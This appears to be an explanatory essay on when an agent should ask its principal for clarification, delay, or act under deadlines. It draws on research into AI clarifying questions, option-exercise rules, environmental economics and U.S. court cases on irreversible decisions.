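A question is useful if the answer could change what the employee does. Its **value of information** is how much better a result he can expect by acting after hearing the answer than by acting now. He should ask when this value outweighs the burden of asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz with treating clarification as this kind of decision in 2000.

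Compare two questions the employee could send:

- "Should I end the Leeds lease, or take Leeds off this quarter's plan?"
- "Is this because of the rent or because of the roof?"

The first question separates the two readings, so he would know from the answer what to do. Asking it is worth £19,100 after allowing for the day's delay. Suppose the rent and the roof are equally likely reasons, and that either could lead her to end the lease or to change the plan. He would then learn something about her thinking from the answer to the second question but be exactly as unsure about the lease, and waiting for that answer would cost him an expected £900.

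The second question looks better if he counts only how much uncertainty it removes. An answer equally likely to go either way carries one bit of information, compared with 0.47 bits for an answer he can predict with 90% confidence. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticize methods that choose questions by information gain for counting only this reduction in uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) partly avoids the problem by having the agent ask only when it expects the answer to clarify the user's goal and improve its later use of tools.

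Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that predicts how users with different intentions would answer a question and what it would do after each answer. It asks only if the answers would improve its next action enough to justify the question. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also scored about six percentage points higher than one that always asked. A language model simulated the user, so these results do not show how real people would respond to the questions.

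The principal must also be able to answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives four conditions for a good clarifying question to a user:

- The model would otherwise have given a wrong answer.
- The question is relevant, and the user can answer it.
- The model could not have found the answer without the user.
- The model knows enough to use the reply.

"Do you want notice under clause 14 or clause 15?" probably fails the second condition, because few managers know their leases by heart. It also fails the third, because the employee can read the lease himself. "Shall I go ahead with Leeds?" fails less obviously, because the manager would say yes whichever thing she meant, and the employee still wouldn't know which it was.

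### Acting first and inviting a correction

When the principal can easily correct a mistake, acting can take the place of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when the user could correct their assistant afterwards with little effort, it often gained nothing by asking first. In Leeds, telling the manager about the change to the plan serves the same purpose as asking her, and she needs to reply only if he got it wrong.

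*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compared clearer instructions at the start with explanations after a failure. The table shows the share of computer tasks each model completed on all three runs.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries, told only that it failed | Retries, told what went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
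| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

All three models did best when they received explanations after a failure. Part of the gain came from having up to five extra attempts. The simulated user had also seen information from the test's scoring. An agent can try again after choosing the wrong file format, but not after ending a lease, so the comparison supports acting first only when the agent can undo the first attempt.

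### How late an answer can come

An answer may be worth less if the agent has already done much of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this in more than 6,000 runs with four AI models by removing information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it later. The agents could not ask for the information but received it at a fixed point, measured against the number of actions that an agent with full instructions needed. This test varied only when the answer came, whereas tests such as that of Liu and colleagues measure whether an agent holds back at all.

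The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the average chance that an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Goal" means the instructions did not make clear what to produce, and "input" means they did not say where to find the data.

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
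| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped greatly 10% of the way through and hardly at all after the midpoint. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, the user wanted a CSV file but the agents had started to produce JSON. Agents that learned this at 10% produced the right file from the start. At 50%, two of three models had to discard several steps, and by 90% all three had finished the task in the wrong format.

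In the code-repair tasks, even an answer 90% of the way through was better than no answer, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none. In the tool-use tasks, the clearest drop below the baseline came with input supplied at 90%, and that result is based on 28 combinations of model and task. The third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, was so hard that agents usually failed even with full instructions, so timing made little difference.

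Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how far the agent has committed itself. They propose that the value of an answer at time t is at most:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. The formula assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. An agent can therefore keep a late answer useful by starting with steps that suit every reading or that it can reverse. In Leeds, the manager's answer keeps most of its value until the letter reaches the landlord.

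In another 300 sessions, the researchers gave three models a way to ask questions and told them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These sessions used the simulated-company tasks, where timing had made little difference, so they show that the models asked late but not how much the delay hurt their results.

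### Several agents and one manager

The manager may have several people or AI agents waiting for answers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model AI agents that share one human. Each agent's task lacks one piece of information but may include other work that does not depend on it. Time passes in equal periods, and each period has four steps:

1. A central program decides whether to submit a question for one of the agents.
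2. The human is available with probability a, and if available can answer one waiting question.
3. Each agent searches the records, does some of its other work, or waits.
4. If a search succeeds, the agent withdraws any question it still has waiting.

The program's objective is to keep the total penalty low. Each period of delay on a task adds w, each search adds c, each question adds κ for the interruption, and each answer adds η for the human's time. If an agent withdraws a question before the human answers it, the total includes κ but not η for that question.

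The agent does not know whether the records contain what it needs. Here p is the probability that they do, and α is the probability that a single search would then find it. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

This is the calculation behind the manager's silent days, with failed searches in place of unanswered messages. An agent with no other work left should search until it reaches a certain number of failures and then ask. While its question is waiting and the human is away, it should keep searching as long as:

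q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The bracket is what a successful search would save, namely the human's time and an average wait of 1/a periods.

In one of the paper's examples, delay and answers each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is available half the time. There is a 60% chance that the records hold the information, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The chance that a search succeeds starts at 30% and falls to 2% after five failures, at which point an agent with a waiting question should stop searching. When it should first ask depends on the cost of interrupting:

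| Cost of interrupting (κ) | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. In another example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, but if it has one unit of other work, it should ask at once and carry on working. Asking at once raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%, but is still better overall than searching first. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention. The employee in Leeds should likewise send his question straight away, then read the minutes and do the work that both readings require.

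Which task the human should answer first depends on all the tasks that are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the human should answer A first. If a third task needs an answer that only the human can give, the human should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the human free for the third task.

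Wang and colleagues therefore propose a policy that estimates how much the two tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing the human. If only the human can answer both tasks' questions and neither agent has other work, the estimate is the smaller delay penalty multiplied by the average wait. For example, if the delay penalties are 4 and 1 and the human is available half the time, the average wait is 2 and the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2.

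Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. It saved 18% compared with always asking and 29% compared with searching once and then asking. In a trial where AI agents chose suppliers, when the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy saved an average of 11% compared with one that ignored the sharing. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely between them. When the human was always available and searching was expensive, the policy did no better than always asking.

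The model assumes that the program has all the probabilities, that every answer and successful search is correct, and that an agent never acts on a guess. The last assumption rules out the employee's main alternative, changing the plan while he waits. The results therefore help decide when to send a question and which question to answer first, but not when an agent may act without an answer.

### Interruptions and unread approvals

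A question takes some of the manager's time and concentration, even if she answers it immediately. Suppose this is worth £15 per question. An answer about one of the routine messages described earlier saves only an expected £10, so the employee should not ask. The £15 hardly matters when the question is about the lease.

How much a question disrupts someone also depends on when it arrives. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey, which showed that interruptions harm people's work more at some moments than at others. Wang and colleagues point out that people often check in and answer several questions in one sitting. The employee can save his minor questions for one of these check-ins and send the one about the lease at once.

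People who are asked often may also start approving requests without reading them. Waghmare and Sufi's guard against leaks, for example, would have required more than one approval per harmless run on average. Someone who found nearly all of these requests harmless would have little reason to read the next one carefully.

Suppose the employee asks, "Shall I end the lease?" and there is an even chance that the manager says yes without reading the question. He learns nothing from a yes given that way, so the value of waiting falls from 35.1 to 25.1. Waiting is still better than acting today, but there is now a 5% chance that he ends the lease by mistake, believing that she authorised it.

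He can reduce this risk by asking a question that "yes" does not answer. If he asks whether to end the lease or change the plan and she replies "OK", he knows to ask again. The lease matters enough to justify interrupting her a second time.

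## When doing nothing also closes off choices

Suppose the Leeds lease lets the company leave early only if the landlord receives notice by 5 p.m. today. Otherwise, the company must keep the warehouse and pay the rent until the lease runs out. The employee still does not know what his manager meant. Both giving notice and waiting until tomorrow would take a choice away from her, because notice gives up the warehouse and waiting has the same effect as deciding to stay.

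A measure that compares every action with doing nothing cannot detect this. With inaction as its baseline, relative reachability gives doing nothing a penalty of zero whatever happens at 5 p.m. The employee should instead compare both choices with what the manager can still do at 4 p.m., when all three outcomes in the earlier example are available. By that comparison, doing nothing removes one of the three outcomes and scores 1/3, while giving notice scores 2/3. Giving notice still closes off more, but the difference is much smaller than it looked.

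### Deadlines, lapsing rights and growing damage

Inaction can become final in three ways, which leave the agent with different things to do.

A deadline makes an act impossible after a certain moment. If the last lorry before a holiday leaves at five, nobody can load stock onto it at six. Pindyck gives the example of a firm that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one of them. The agent usually cannot postpone such a deadline, because the competitor has no reason to wait.

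Some rights lapse if their holder doesn't use them in time, as when a litigant misses the deadline for an appeal. The company's right to leave Leeds early is one of these. The other party granted that right and may agree to extend it, so the employee can ask them for more time.

Growing damage has no single cut-off. When a leak spreads across a warehouse floor or fruit rots in a container, each hour of waiting makes the loss a little larger.

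Waiting before a deadline or a lapse often does no harm until shortly before the end, so the employee should spend the afternoon trying to reach his manager. But when damage is growing, waiting makes things worse from the first hour.

### Leeds when the right expires at 5 p.m.

Ending the lease today still gains £40,000 if he is right and loses £200,000 if he is wrong, but ending it tomorrow is now impossible. Waiting, which was worth £35,100 at 90% confidence, is therefore worth nothing.

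The employee faces a now-or-never choice, and the threshold for giving notice falls from 99.5% back to 83.3%. At 90%, giving notice has an expected value of £16,000, so he should end the lease if he hears nothing, even though he should have waited yesterday with the same message and the same doubt.

Sometimes it is better to let a deadline pass, even though acting and not acting are both final. If he were only 50% sure that she meant the lease, giving notice would lose an expected £80,000, so he should let the right lapse.

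However, he should not send the notice at lunchtime. If there is a 40% chance that she replies by 4.30, waiting until then has an expected value of £24,000, because he can expect £36,000 if she replies and £16,000 if she does not. He should also leave a margin before the deadline. Suppose that waiting from 4.30 to 4.55 adds a 2% chance of a reply and a 3% chance that the notice arrives too late. The extra chance of a reply is worth £400, but the risk of missing the deadline costs about £490, so he should send the notice at 4.30.

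He should also check whether the lapse is final. The landlord might let the company buy its way out of the lease next week. If that cost £20,000, waiting for the manager's answer would be worth 0.9 × (£40,000 − £20,000), or £18,000, slightly better than giving notice today. If it cost £25,000, waiting would be worth £13,500, and he should give notice.

### Paying to keep the choice open

The employee may be able to avoid the choice by taking a **holding action**, a limited, temporary step that keeps an option open until he knows what the principal meant. For example, he could offer the landlord a fee to extend the 5 p.m. deadline by a day.

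The company should pay no more for the extension than the difference between what the employee can expect with it and without it. The next table gives this difference in thousands of pounds, assuming the manager will reply tomorrow.

| Chance that she meant the lease | Best expected result by 5 p.m. today | Expected result with an extra day | Most the extension is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
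| 50% | 0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 83.3% | 0 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 90% | 16 | 35.1 | 19.1 |
| 99% | 37.6 | 38.6 | 1.0 |

The extension is worth most when he is 83.3% confident that she meant the lease, the point at which giving notice and letting the right lapse are equally good. Below that point he would let the right lapse, so her answer helps only if she meant the lease, which becomes more likely as his confidence rises. Above it he would give notice, so her answer helps only if she didn't mean the lease, which becomes less likely as his confidence rises. Someone who can't decide between two final acts should therefore be more willing to pay for time than someone who strongly favours one of them.

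These figures are upper limits. If there is only a 50% chance that she replies tomorrow, the extension is worth £9,100 at 90% confidence. The request also reveals to the landlord that the company is thinking of leaving, and this can't be undone. He may raise his fee or look for another tenant.

The employee could instead give notice today on condition that the company may withdraw it until noon tomorrow. At 90% confidence this is worth £20,000, slightly more than the extension, because the company loses no time if the manager did want to leave. If nobody acts tomorrow, the company leaves, whereas with the extension it would stay. If the employee might be unreachable himself tomorrow, he should choose the arrangement whose default outcome he prefers.

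### An intruder on the server

The calculation is different when damage grows over time. Suppose an engineer looks after the production server that handles a company's customer orders. His manager writes, "Don't touch the production server until I'm back", and boards a flight. An hour later, the engineer finds that an intruder has broken in and is corrupting records, costing the company £10,000 an hour.

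She wrote the message before the intrusion. She may have meant "make no routine changes", in which case she would want him to step in now. Or she may have meant "leave everything on that machine to me", because she is halfway through a data transfer that an interruption would spoil. The damage will end once she replies, because she will either tell him to disconnect the server or block the intruder herself.

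If there is a 25% chance that she replies in any given hour, the average wait is four hours (1/0.25), which costs the company £40,000. Waiting is worthwhile only if her answer is worth more than that.

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that she meant him to leave everything alone. If he disconnects the server by mistake, redoing the transfer will cost £15,000. Her answer would save an expected 20% of that, or £3,000, so he should disconnect the server immediately.

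Wiping the server would also remove the intruder, but it would delete orders that exist nowhere else. If a mistaken wipe costs £500,000, her answer is worth £100,000. If wiping were his only remedy, he should let the damage continue and keep trying to reach her.

He can instead disconnect the server today and wait for her reply before deciding whether to take the irreversible step of wiping it. The intruder can do no more harm, the orders are still there, and he can reconnect the machine in a minute. If the company loses £500 an hour in sales while the server is offline, waiting for her answer costs £2,000 on average instead of £40,000.

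The £40,000 average is based on a constant £10,000 of damage an hour. If each hour costs 20% more than the last, an engineer who waits for a reply however long it takes will lose an average of £100,000. If each hour costs at least a third more than the last, the average has no limit, because the hourly damage grows at least as fast as the chance of still having no reply shrinks.

He should therefore keep waiting only while the chance of a reply in the next hour, multiplied by the value of the answer, exceeds the damage in that hour. If wiping were the only remedy, an hour's wait would be worth 25% of £100,000, or £25,000. The hourly damage grows by 20% each hour, from £24,900 in the sixth hour to £29,900 in the seventh, so he should wait six hours and then wipe the server. If he starts to doubt that she is reading her messages, he should stop waiting sooner.

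### Reversible does not mean authorised

The criterion does not permit the employee to take a holding action, because a holding action is not a reading of the command. "Drop the Leeds warehouse" cannot mean "buy another day from the landlord". An extension does differ from asking for a rent reduction, because it leaves both readings available and carries out neither, but his authority to arrange it has to come from somewhere other than the criterion.

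His authority to pay may come from his ordinary job. If he can spend up to £5,000 without approval and the landlord wants £2,000, he can pay. If the landlord wants £12,000, the company would gain by paying, by the calculation, but he should take the decision to someone who can approve it, such as the finance director. If he can't reach anyone before 5 p.m., he has to choose between notice and lapse, though he knows of a better course.

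The command can also rule out a holding action. The engineer may disconnect the server because his job includes protecting it and because, on a plausible reading, the message forbids only routine changes. If his manager had written, "Don't touch the production server, even if someone is attacking it", he would have to leave it connected, even though reconnecting it would be easy. He could still call the airline, warn his colleagues, or ask his manager's deputy to overrule her.

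Without this limit, an agent could justify almost any interference by pointing out that somebody could reverse it later. A temporary step can also close off choices if it lasts too long. After a month offline, the company would have lost customers that reconnecting the server would not bring back. The engineer should immediately tell his manager what he has done, and decide at the outset when he will review it.

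### Settling the matter beforehand

A principal can spare her agent this problem by telling him in advance what to do if a right is about to lapse and he cannot reach her. The American stock options market has such an arrangement for call options, which give the right to buy shares only until a certain date. Without it, a holder who forgot about a profitable option would lose the profit.

OCC, the clearing house for these options, therefore uses a procedure called exercise by exception. According to the Options Industry Council's investor guide *Options Exercise*, OCC exercises every expiring stock option that is at least one cent in the money, meaning profitable at the closing price, unless the brokerage firm instructs it not to. The Council objects to calling this "automatic", because the firm always has a choice. It advises customers to give their brokers explicit instructions, partly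 because a firm may set its own threshold. A customer may have good reason to let a profitable option expire, since exercising a call means paying for the shares, and a gain of one cent a share may not cover the commission.

Exercise is irrevocable, so in this market a holder who says nothing ends up taking an irreversible step. That default makes sense only at the very end of the option's life. In an example from the guide, a share trades at $32.80, and an option to buy it at $32.50 has two weeks left and sells for $1.10. A holder who exercises now and sells the share makes 30 cents, while one who sells the option gets $1.10. The extra 80 cents is the option's time value, the amount buyers will pay for two more weeks to decide. At expiry the time value is gone, and the holder can only take the profit or lose it.

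Automatic exercise also requires a reliable closing price. When an exchange suspends trading in a share for a long time, OCC will typically stop exercising the options on it automatically. The Options Industry Council's *How Trading Halts May Impact Option Investors* explains that the holder must then judge what the shares are worth and tell the broker to exercise. If the holder gives no instruction, the option expires with no value, at a time when the holder may find it hardest to decide.

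People let valuable rights lapse. Pendleton and Robinson (2021), in *Why walk away from an easy gain in wealth*, studied a British scheme that gives employees options on their company's shares, and found that 14% of participants did not exercise profitable options. This was more common among those who had less experience of the scheme or felt they knew little about finance. Some may have had good reasons, but the pattern suggests others did not understand what they were giving up. Some American companies exercise expiring options on their employees' behalf. NASPP, an association for people who run company share plans, says expired options are a common source of lawsuits, and that these can be very costly even for a company that stated the expiry date clearly.

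Exercise by exception works because nearly every holder wants a profit and the closing price shows whether there is one. A lease has no closing price, so a manager who wants a similar arrangement has to supply the test herself. She might write, "If you can't reach me before a right to end a lease lapses, give notice on any site that is more than half empty, and let the others lapse." The employee would then count the empty racks in Leeds instead of guessing what "drop" meant. The test will sometimes be wrong, but she will have chosen that risk, and she can override the test for any site she wants to treat differently.

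### Pollution and the cost of preventing it

Environmental economists have argued for decades about a problem in which both action and inaction are hard to undo. For example, a factory might release a pollutant that builds up and lasts for years. Society can pay for equipment to prevent this, but cannot get the money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes how people who expect to learn more may want either to emit less today, to avoid permanent damage, or to invest less in equipment, to avoid wasting money.

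*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) distinguishes sunk costs, which are money that society cannot recover after adopting a policy, from "sunk benefits", which are lasting damage that the policy prevents. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. Omitting sunk costs makes early action look too attractive, while omitting sunk benefits makes it look not attractive enough. The original land problem of Arrow, Fisher and Henry had only one irreversible choice, so it always favoured caution about development.

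Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through an example with invented figures. Emissions of 300,000 tons a year add to a pollutant that decays by 2% a year, and each ton that remains does $20 of harm a year. A government can permanently end the emissions at a cost of $2 billion. It can do so now or decide in ten years, when it will know whether the annual harm per ton has fallen to $10 or risen to $30. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the discount rate is 4%.

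Ending the emissions now would prevent harm worth $2.5 billion, so an ordinary analysis favours it by $0.5 billion. The comparison with waiting comes out differently. With K for the cost of the policy, r for the discount rate and T for the ten years, waiting saves:

K × (1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion

If the government waits, it keeps its $2 billion for ten years and then has only an even chance of spending it. But waiting costs $0.824 billion for the pollution released during those years, and $0.419 billion for later pollution that the government will allow if the harm turns out to be low. These costs total $1.243 billion, which is $0.087 billion less than the savings from waiting, so waiting is better.

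With the result so close, changing one assumption can reverse it. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays by 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Future harm is either $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Government can later recover 90% of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

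Slower decay makes the pollution harder to undo, which favours acting now. Being able to recover most of the cost also favours acting now, because it makes the policy easier to undo. In this example, early action is better only if the government can recover at least about three quarters of the cost. Both results agree with the criterion for commands, since they favour the choice that society can more easily take back.

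In the case with harm of $0 or $40, waiting becomes more attractive even though the worst outcome is worse than before. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", after the bad news principle in investment. If the harm turns out to be high, the government will act in ten years anyway. Only low harm would make it regret having acted early, and it would regret this more at $0 than at $10.

In the 1998 paper, where the government can act at any time, more uncertainty always leads to more delay. With similar figures, harm of $16 a ton would justify acting if it were sure to stay at that level, but if the harm fluctuates by 20% a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32. Pindyck explains that adopting a policy commits society to a permanent cost, while waiting briefly adds only the emissions from that period.

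That explanation also shows when his result should not guide an agent. On an ordinary day, leaving the Leeds lease alone commits the company to one more day's rent, much as a month's delay commits society to one more month's pollution. At one minute to five on the last day, waiting another minute permanently gives up the right to leave, so the argument for delay no longer applies.

In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr model a pollutant whose amount fluctuates unpredictably, and they reach a different conclusion. When the fluctuations are small, more uncertainty may justify acting either earlier or later, depending on the cost of cutting emissions and the damage this would prevent. When they are large enough, society should cut emissions immediately.

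The main reason is that Saphores and Carr assume damage rises faster than the amount of pollutant, so a bad year does more harm than a good year prevents. Larger fluctuations then raise the average damage, while the cost of the equipment stays the same. In their model the fluctuations also grow with the amount of pollutant, so cutting emissions makes them smaller. When Pindyck lets the amount of pollutant fluctuate in his 1998 paper, the size of the fluctuations doesn't depend on how much pollutant there is, so cutting emissions doesn't reduce them. He again finds that uncertainty favours delay.

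Sunk costs seem to have the larger effect more often in this literature. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, report that they often outweigh irreversible damage. But these results come mostly from simplified models and depend on assumptions about how long damage lasts, how much of the cost society can recover, and whether uncertainty raises the average harm. An agent with an ambiguous command should make similar estimates, but over hours instead of decades: how much of each choice the principal could take back, and how much she would lose before she could next give an instruction.

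Sims and Finnoff also consider tipping points, beyond which damage becomes irreversible. Society may reach one when the damage passes a critical level or through a random event, and may not know beforehand when. The engineer faces the same difficulty if the intruder could find the company's backups at any moment. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this in the next hour and losing the backups would cost £400,000. That adds an expected £20,000 to the cost of waiting an hour, which is twice the damage he can see on his screen.

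## How the law handles mistakes that cannot be corrected

The engineer had to weigh a permanent loss against a growing one, with little time and no answer from his manager. Judges make similar choices and have to give their reasons. They have argued about which mistakes are final, and who should bear the risk of them, in cases about life support, missed appeals, stranded goods and orders made before a trial.

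### A patient who cannot say what she wants

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) concerned Nancy Cruzan, whose car overturned in January 1983. Paramedics restored her heartbeat and breathing, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and permanent damage generally occurs after six. She entered a persistent vegetative state, in which a person has reflexes but shows no sign of awareness. Surgeons gave her a feeding tube, and medical experts testified that she could live another thirty years.

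When it was clear that she would not recover, her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her. The staff refused to stop without a court's approval, because stopping would kill her.

Her wishes were unclear, much as a command can be. About a year before the accident, she had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least "halfway normally", but she had not mentioned feeding tubes. The trial judge thought the remark was enough and allowed the parents' request. The Missouri Supreme Court reversed his decision because it required "clear and convincing" evidence of the patient's own wishes. That standard falls between the usual civil test of more likely than not and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

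Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows a state to require this much evidence, though they did not say that every state must. Chief Justice Rehnquist argued that a mistaken decision to stop treatment could not be corrected, while a mistaken decision to continue might be if medicine advanced, new evidence of the patient's wishes appeared, or the law changed. The patient might also die unexpectedly, which would limit the effect of continuing by mistake. Missouri could therefore place more of the risk of error on the people who wanted to end treatment.

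Justice Brennan, writing for three dissenters, replied that both mistakes are irrevocable for the patient. If she would have refused treatment, every further year keeps her in a condition she wanted to avoid, prolongs her family's suffering and distorts the memory she leaves behind, and stopping later cannot undo that harm. He also doubted that waiting would reveal anything. Her brain had deteriorated so much that apparently only a transplant could have restored consciousness, and he called discovering new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible".

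Rehnquist considered a mistake correctable if somebody could still change the decision, while Brennan considered it correctable only if somebody could restore what the patient had lost in the meantime. If an irreversible action is one whose effects the principal cannot undo, Brennan was right that both choices are irreversible. But a mistaken decision to stop does all its harm at once, while a mistaken decision to continue does harm day by day, like the intruder on the server, until somebody ends it. Rehnquist was therefore right that continuing left something to decide later.

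That later choice is valuable only if somebody learns something first, and here events supported Rehnquist's reasoning. Within months, former co-workers came forward who remembered Cruzan talking about how she would want to be treated. On December 14, 1990, a Missouri judge found the evidence clear and convincing and allowed the tube to be removed. She died twelve days later. But the witnesses came forward after newspapers across the country had covered the case, and few families can count on such publicity. The ruling also came nearly eight years after the accident.

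If nobody expects to learn more, the now-or-never threshold applies. If wrongly stopping treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, a court should grant the parents' request only when there is more than a 75% chance that she would have wanted treatment stopped, which is roughly what many lawyers understand by clear and convincing evidence. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard.

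People disagree widely about how bad it would be to live for decades in Cruzan's condition, but a single standard of proof treats them as if they agreed. Brennan pointed out that a stricter standard reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. He thought this was acceptable when it protected someone's exercise of a fundamental right, but he thought Missouri's standard obstructed it.

The parents had the burden of proof, but their daughter would suffer the consequences of either mistake, so it is also misleading to say that the parents bore the risk. Unlike the rule of lenity, Missouri's standard does not move the risk to the government. It protects patients who would have wanted to live at the expense of those who would not, and the court cannot tell which kind of patient a case involves.

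A written instruction could have settled the matter. The majority compared Missouri's standard with the law of wills, which generally requires writing even though this sometimes defeats what a person wanted. But in the surveys Brennan cited, only 9% to 23% of Americans had put their treatment wishes in writing. A strict rule may prompt more people to do so, much as Elhauge's default rule prompts legislatures to respond, but it cannot help someone who is already unconscious.

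Brennan also warned that doctors may hesitate to begin a treatment they will find hard to stop. Surgeons had implanted Cruzan's tube partly to help her recover, while there was still some hope. If families expect such a treatment to be permanent, some will refuse it, and the patient will lose a chance to recover.

### An appeal that lapses

Continuing Cruzan's treatment left a later decision possible. When a convicted person has a deadline for an appeal, doing nothing usually ends the matter.

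*Roe v. Flores-Ortega* (2000), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a missed deadline to appeal. Lucio Flores-Ortega had pleaded guilty to second-degree murder in California. On November 10, 1993, the judge sentenced him to 15 years to life and told him he had 60 days to appeal. His public defender, Nancy Kops, wrote "bring appeal papers" in her file but never filed a notice of appeal. He believed she had promised to file, but she had no specific memory of it. He was apparently in lockup and unable to communicate with her for the first 90 days, so the deadline passed before he could ask what had happened. When he tried to file a notice himself in March 1994, the court clerk rejected it as too late.

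A lawyer must file a notice of appeal if her client tells her to, and a client who tells her not to appeal cannot complain later that she obeyed. Two federal appeals courts had also required lawyers to file when the client gave no instruction either way. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule, along with any rule that a lawyer must always discuss an appeal with her client.

Instead, Justice O'Connor's majority opinion requires a lawyer to consult her client when there is reason to think either of two things:

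- A rational defendant would want to appeal, for example because there are arguable grounds.
- This particular defendant has reasonably shown his lawyer that he is interested in appealing.

Consulting means explaining the advantages and disadvantages of an appeal and making a reasonable effort to find out what the client wants. O'Connor expected the duty to apply in the vast majority of cases. Her main example of an exception was a client who pleads guilty expecting a two-year sentence and receives it. The judge tells him about his right to appeal, he shows no interest, and his lawyer sees no arguable grounds for one. Justice Souter, writing for three justices, would have required consultation almost always. He could see no strategic reason to let a client lose the chance to appeal without any advice.

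The duty to consult requires a lawyer to ask while she can still act on her client's answer. Kops needed to ask at or soon after the sentencing, because her client would be out of reach for longer than the appeal period. The justices did not say what a lawyer should do if she has a duty to consult but cannot reach her client in time.

The sensible course is to file a notice of appeal, which is generally one sentence long. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Garza v. Idaho* (2019) explains that the requirements are minimal because the deadline is often short, 42 days in Idaho and 14 in federal court, and may pass before the client has trial transcripts or a lawyer for the appeal. A federal notice needs to identify only who is appealing, which judgment, and to which court, and the arguments can be worked out later.

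Once an appeal is filed, a client who decides against it can drop it. In federal court, for example, he can ask for dismissal under Rule 42(b) of the appellate rules. A client who wanted an appeal and finds that his lawyer never filed one has no comparably easy remedy. Filing therefore preserves the client's choice. The majority in *Garza* reasoned that filing is a simple task and that the choice to appeal belongs to the client. They did not rely on the possibility of withdrawal.

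If a wanted appeal is worth 100 to the client and an unnecessary notice harms him by 1, the lawyer should file whenever the chance that the client wants to appeal is above 1/101, or just under 1%. The rule that the justices rejected therefore looks like good advice, and a careful lawyer can follow it even though the Constitution does not require it. The justices were deciding when a lawyer's conduct is so poor that it violates the Constitution. O'Connor wrote that the constitutional guarantee exists to secure a fair trial, not to improve the quality of lawyers' work.

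Filing an appeal is sometimes risky. Gilberto Garza signed two plea agreements giving up his right to appeal and received the ten-year sentence he had agreed to. He then repeatedly told his lawyer to appeal. The lawyer replied that this was "problematic" because of the agreements and let the deadline pass.

Six justices held that the lawyer had failed Garza, since no appeal waiver rules out every possible argument. Garza could still claim, for example, that he had not entered the agreement voluntarily. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the lawyer had reasonably protected Garza from his own decision, because an appeal could have put the benefits of the plea deal at risk. In return for the pleas, Idaho had promised not to file burglary and grand theft charges, not to refer him for federal prosecution over ammunition, and not to seek a sentencing enhancement that could have meant life in prison.

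The majority replied that a notice alone does not necessarily breach an agreement, because the client may raise only arguments that the agreement allows. Some risk of a breach remains. If that risk raised the harm of an unnecessary notice from 1 to 50, the threshold would rise from 1% to 33%. Garza had made his wishes clear, so his lawyer had to file regardless of these figures. If a client had said nothing, the lawyer would have a stronger reason to ask before filing.

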